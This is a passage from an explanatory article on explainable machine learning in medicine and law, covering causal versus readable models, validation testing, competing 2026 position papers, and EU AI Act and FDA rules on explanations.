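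Reading a model correctly also doesn't prevent a causal mistake about the outcome. Suppose a hospital fits a model to the records in the drug example, with the drug as its only input:

predicted risk of death = 18% + 15.6 points if the patient got the drug

This formula is the entire model, so the coefficient of 15.6 describes it exactly. But a reader who concludes that the drug raises the risk of death is wrong, because it helps everyone in the example. Adding severity gives a different formula:

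predicted risk of death = 10% + 40 points if severe − 2 points if treated − 8 points if both

The drug's effect is now correct, at −2 points for mild patients and −10 for severe ones. Both formulas are easy to read, but a reader can't tell from them alone which one supports a causal reading. The reader also has to know that doctors gave the drug more often to severe patients and that severity was the only common cause of treatment and outcome.

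Zapata Gonzalez proposes combining readable models with a causal graph. If a drug prevents deaths by raising blood pressure, one formula predicts blood pressure from the drug and another predicts death from blood pressure. Together they predict how changing the treatment would affect deaths. The combined model answers such what-if questions correctly only if the graph is right.

Readable models have a clear advantage when experts can recognise the fault. In the bail experiment, nearly all the law students who read the model's own rules rejected it, while most who saw the most persuasive surrogate approved the model. But an antibiotic order would look as sensible in a readable sepsis model as in a SHAP chart.

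### Testing instead of explaining

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't give people the reassurance they want about individual predictions. They recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals. Medicine already relies on validation in many cases. Abgrall and colleagues point out that doctors use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work.

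| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from another hospital or later years | Performance that drops outside the training data | A shortcut that works in both places |
| Results for each subgroup | Errors that the overall figure hides | Groups that nobody recorded or compared |
| Hiding or adding a suspected shortcut | Whether the model relies on it | A shortcut that nobody suspects |
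| Monitoring after release | A decline from any cause | Harm done before the decline is noticeable |

Overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a small group of patients. If a model is right for 92% of 950 patients and 52% of another 50, its overall accuracy is 90%. An attribution chart for one patient would not show this problem either, but a table of results by group would.

The main argument against relying on tests alone is that they catch only the problems someone thought to test for. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Validation at a second hospital could easily miss this, because priests visit dying patients there too. The model would fail only when visiting habits changed. Researchers also used heatmaps and altered images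 to find that some COVID-19 models relied on markers such as the "R" beside the patient's right side.

Rare failures are also hard to catch by testing. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no affected patients. A test needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single error might not reveal the pattern behind it.

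These cases show that looking inside a model can uncover faults that ordinary testing would miss, but they are successes that someone chose to report. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, people given no hint about the fault rarely learned enough from explanations to reject a faulty model. A sensible compromise is to use explanations to suggest tests. If "priest's visit" appears on a chart, developers can retrain the model without it and compare the results. They should run the other tests even if nothing suspicious appears.

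Monitoring is also difficult because a useful alert changes the predicted outcome. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. Hospitals therefore need to compare how patients fare with and without the alerts, for example by introducing the alerts in randomly chosen wards first.

Testing a model also doesn't show a defendant why a court refused bail. In one survey that Abgrall and colleagues cite, the public cared more about accuracy than explanations in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke. In other settings, such as criminal justice, people put more value on explanations. Someone may have a right to the reasons for a decision even when the model behind it is accurate.

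### Should researchers rebuild explanation methods or give them up?

Two papers from 2026 give different answers. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explanation methods conflict because researchers don't agree on what a correct explanation is. Karimi says a correct explanation is the true causal model of whatever system the question is about, and urges researchers to put their effort into discovering such models.

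Karimi's paper proves that the true causal model is enough to answer six kinds of questions about the data, the prediction model and its decisions, and that any other causal model gets at least one of the six wrong. The second result follows almost immediately, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model would give and assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two models.

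Karimi concedes that the true causal model is an ideal that people rarely have access to. Hidden common causes can mislead people searching for it, and several causal graphs may fit even unlimited data. Karimi still argues that an approximate causal model is better than none when the stakes are high, but accepts that correlational explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

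Afroogh and colleagues want to stop using post hoc explanations to win users' trust and have experts verify and certify a model's outputs instead. They argue that causal techniques don't "fix" explanation methods, because the necessary assumptions are hard to meet for large neural networks. They regard attribution scores as "hypothesis-generating hints" at best.

One argument against surrogates, the simpler models used to explain complex ones, is that they lead to a paradox. If a surrogate captures a model completely, the model was readable all along and needed no surrogate, but if it doesn't, someone needs another model to explain how the two are related, and so on forever. This argument is not convincing, because an incomplete explanation can still answer a limited question. For example, a surrogate that shows which input to change is useful if the prediction then changes as expected, and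 checking that takes one run of the original model.

Afroogh and colleagues define expert verification as checking predictions against both established knowledge and real-world outcomes. The check against outcomes is more important, because Han and colleagues found that experts trusted models whose explanations matched their knowledge even when the explanations were unfaithful.

Karimi is also one of Afroogh's co-authors, and the two papers agree on a good deal. Both accept that attribution scores can help find faults, and both say that a claim about causes needs causal evidence. They disagree mainly about where the effort should go. Afroogh and colleagues have the better case for deployment, because a hospital can measure a model's errors long before anyone knows the true causes of a disease. Karimi is right, though, that correlations are not enough for choosing a treatment.

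Researchers who study the insides of language models face a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses some requests. A pattern of internal activity that predicts refusal is only correlated with it. To show that the activity affects refusal, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's refusals change. Even then, the result may not hold for new kinds of requests.

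### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on explanations for people who use a high-risk AI system and people affected by it. Article 13, the rule for users, requires the system to be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to Abgrall and colleagues, the Act ensures that users receive relevant information and documentation, but doesn't specify a level of explainability or require explanation tools such as SHAP.

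Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). An accurate list of attribution scores might not be enough, because it describes the model's output but not how an official used that output.

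This right, set out in Article 86, covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act when a decision based on them has legal or similarly significant effects. The list includes areas such as employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, usually counts as high-risk under a separate provision, so the right may not apply to a diagnostic model in a hospital.

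The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the amendment took effect on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
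| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The date from which people can use the right to an explanation is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, gives it as 2 August 2026. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

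The Act does not treat an explanation as evidence of safety. It has separate requirements for risk management and for accuracy and robustness, which a provider can't meet with an explanation alone. Systems that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply. European Parliament Research reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready by October 2026, so providers don't yet know in detail what evidence will be enough.

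In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. In 2024, the FDA and regulators in Canada and Britain published non-binding transparency principles that encourage developers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic.

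The American exemption relies on professionals to check the software's recommendation themselves and doesn't certify that the software is safe. A SHAP chart is a poor basis for that check because it lists what moved the score, not the medical evidence a doctor needs to judge the recommendation.
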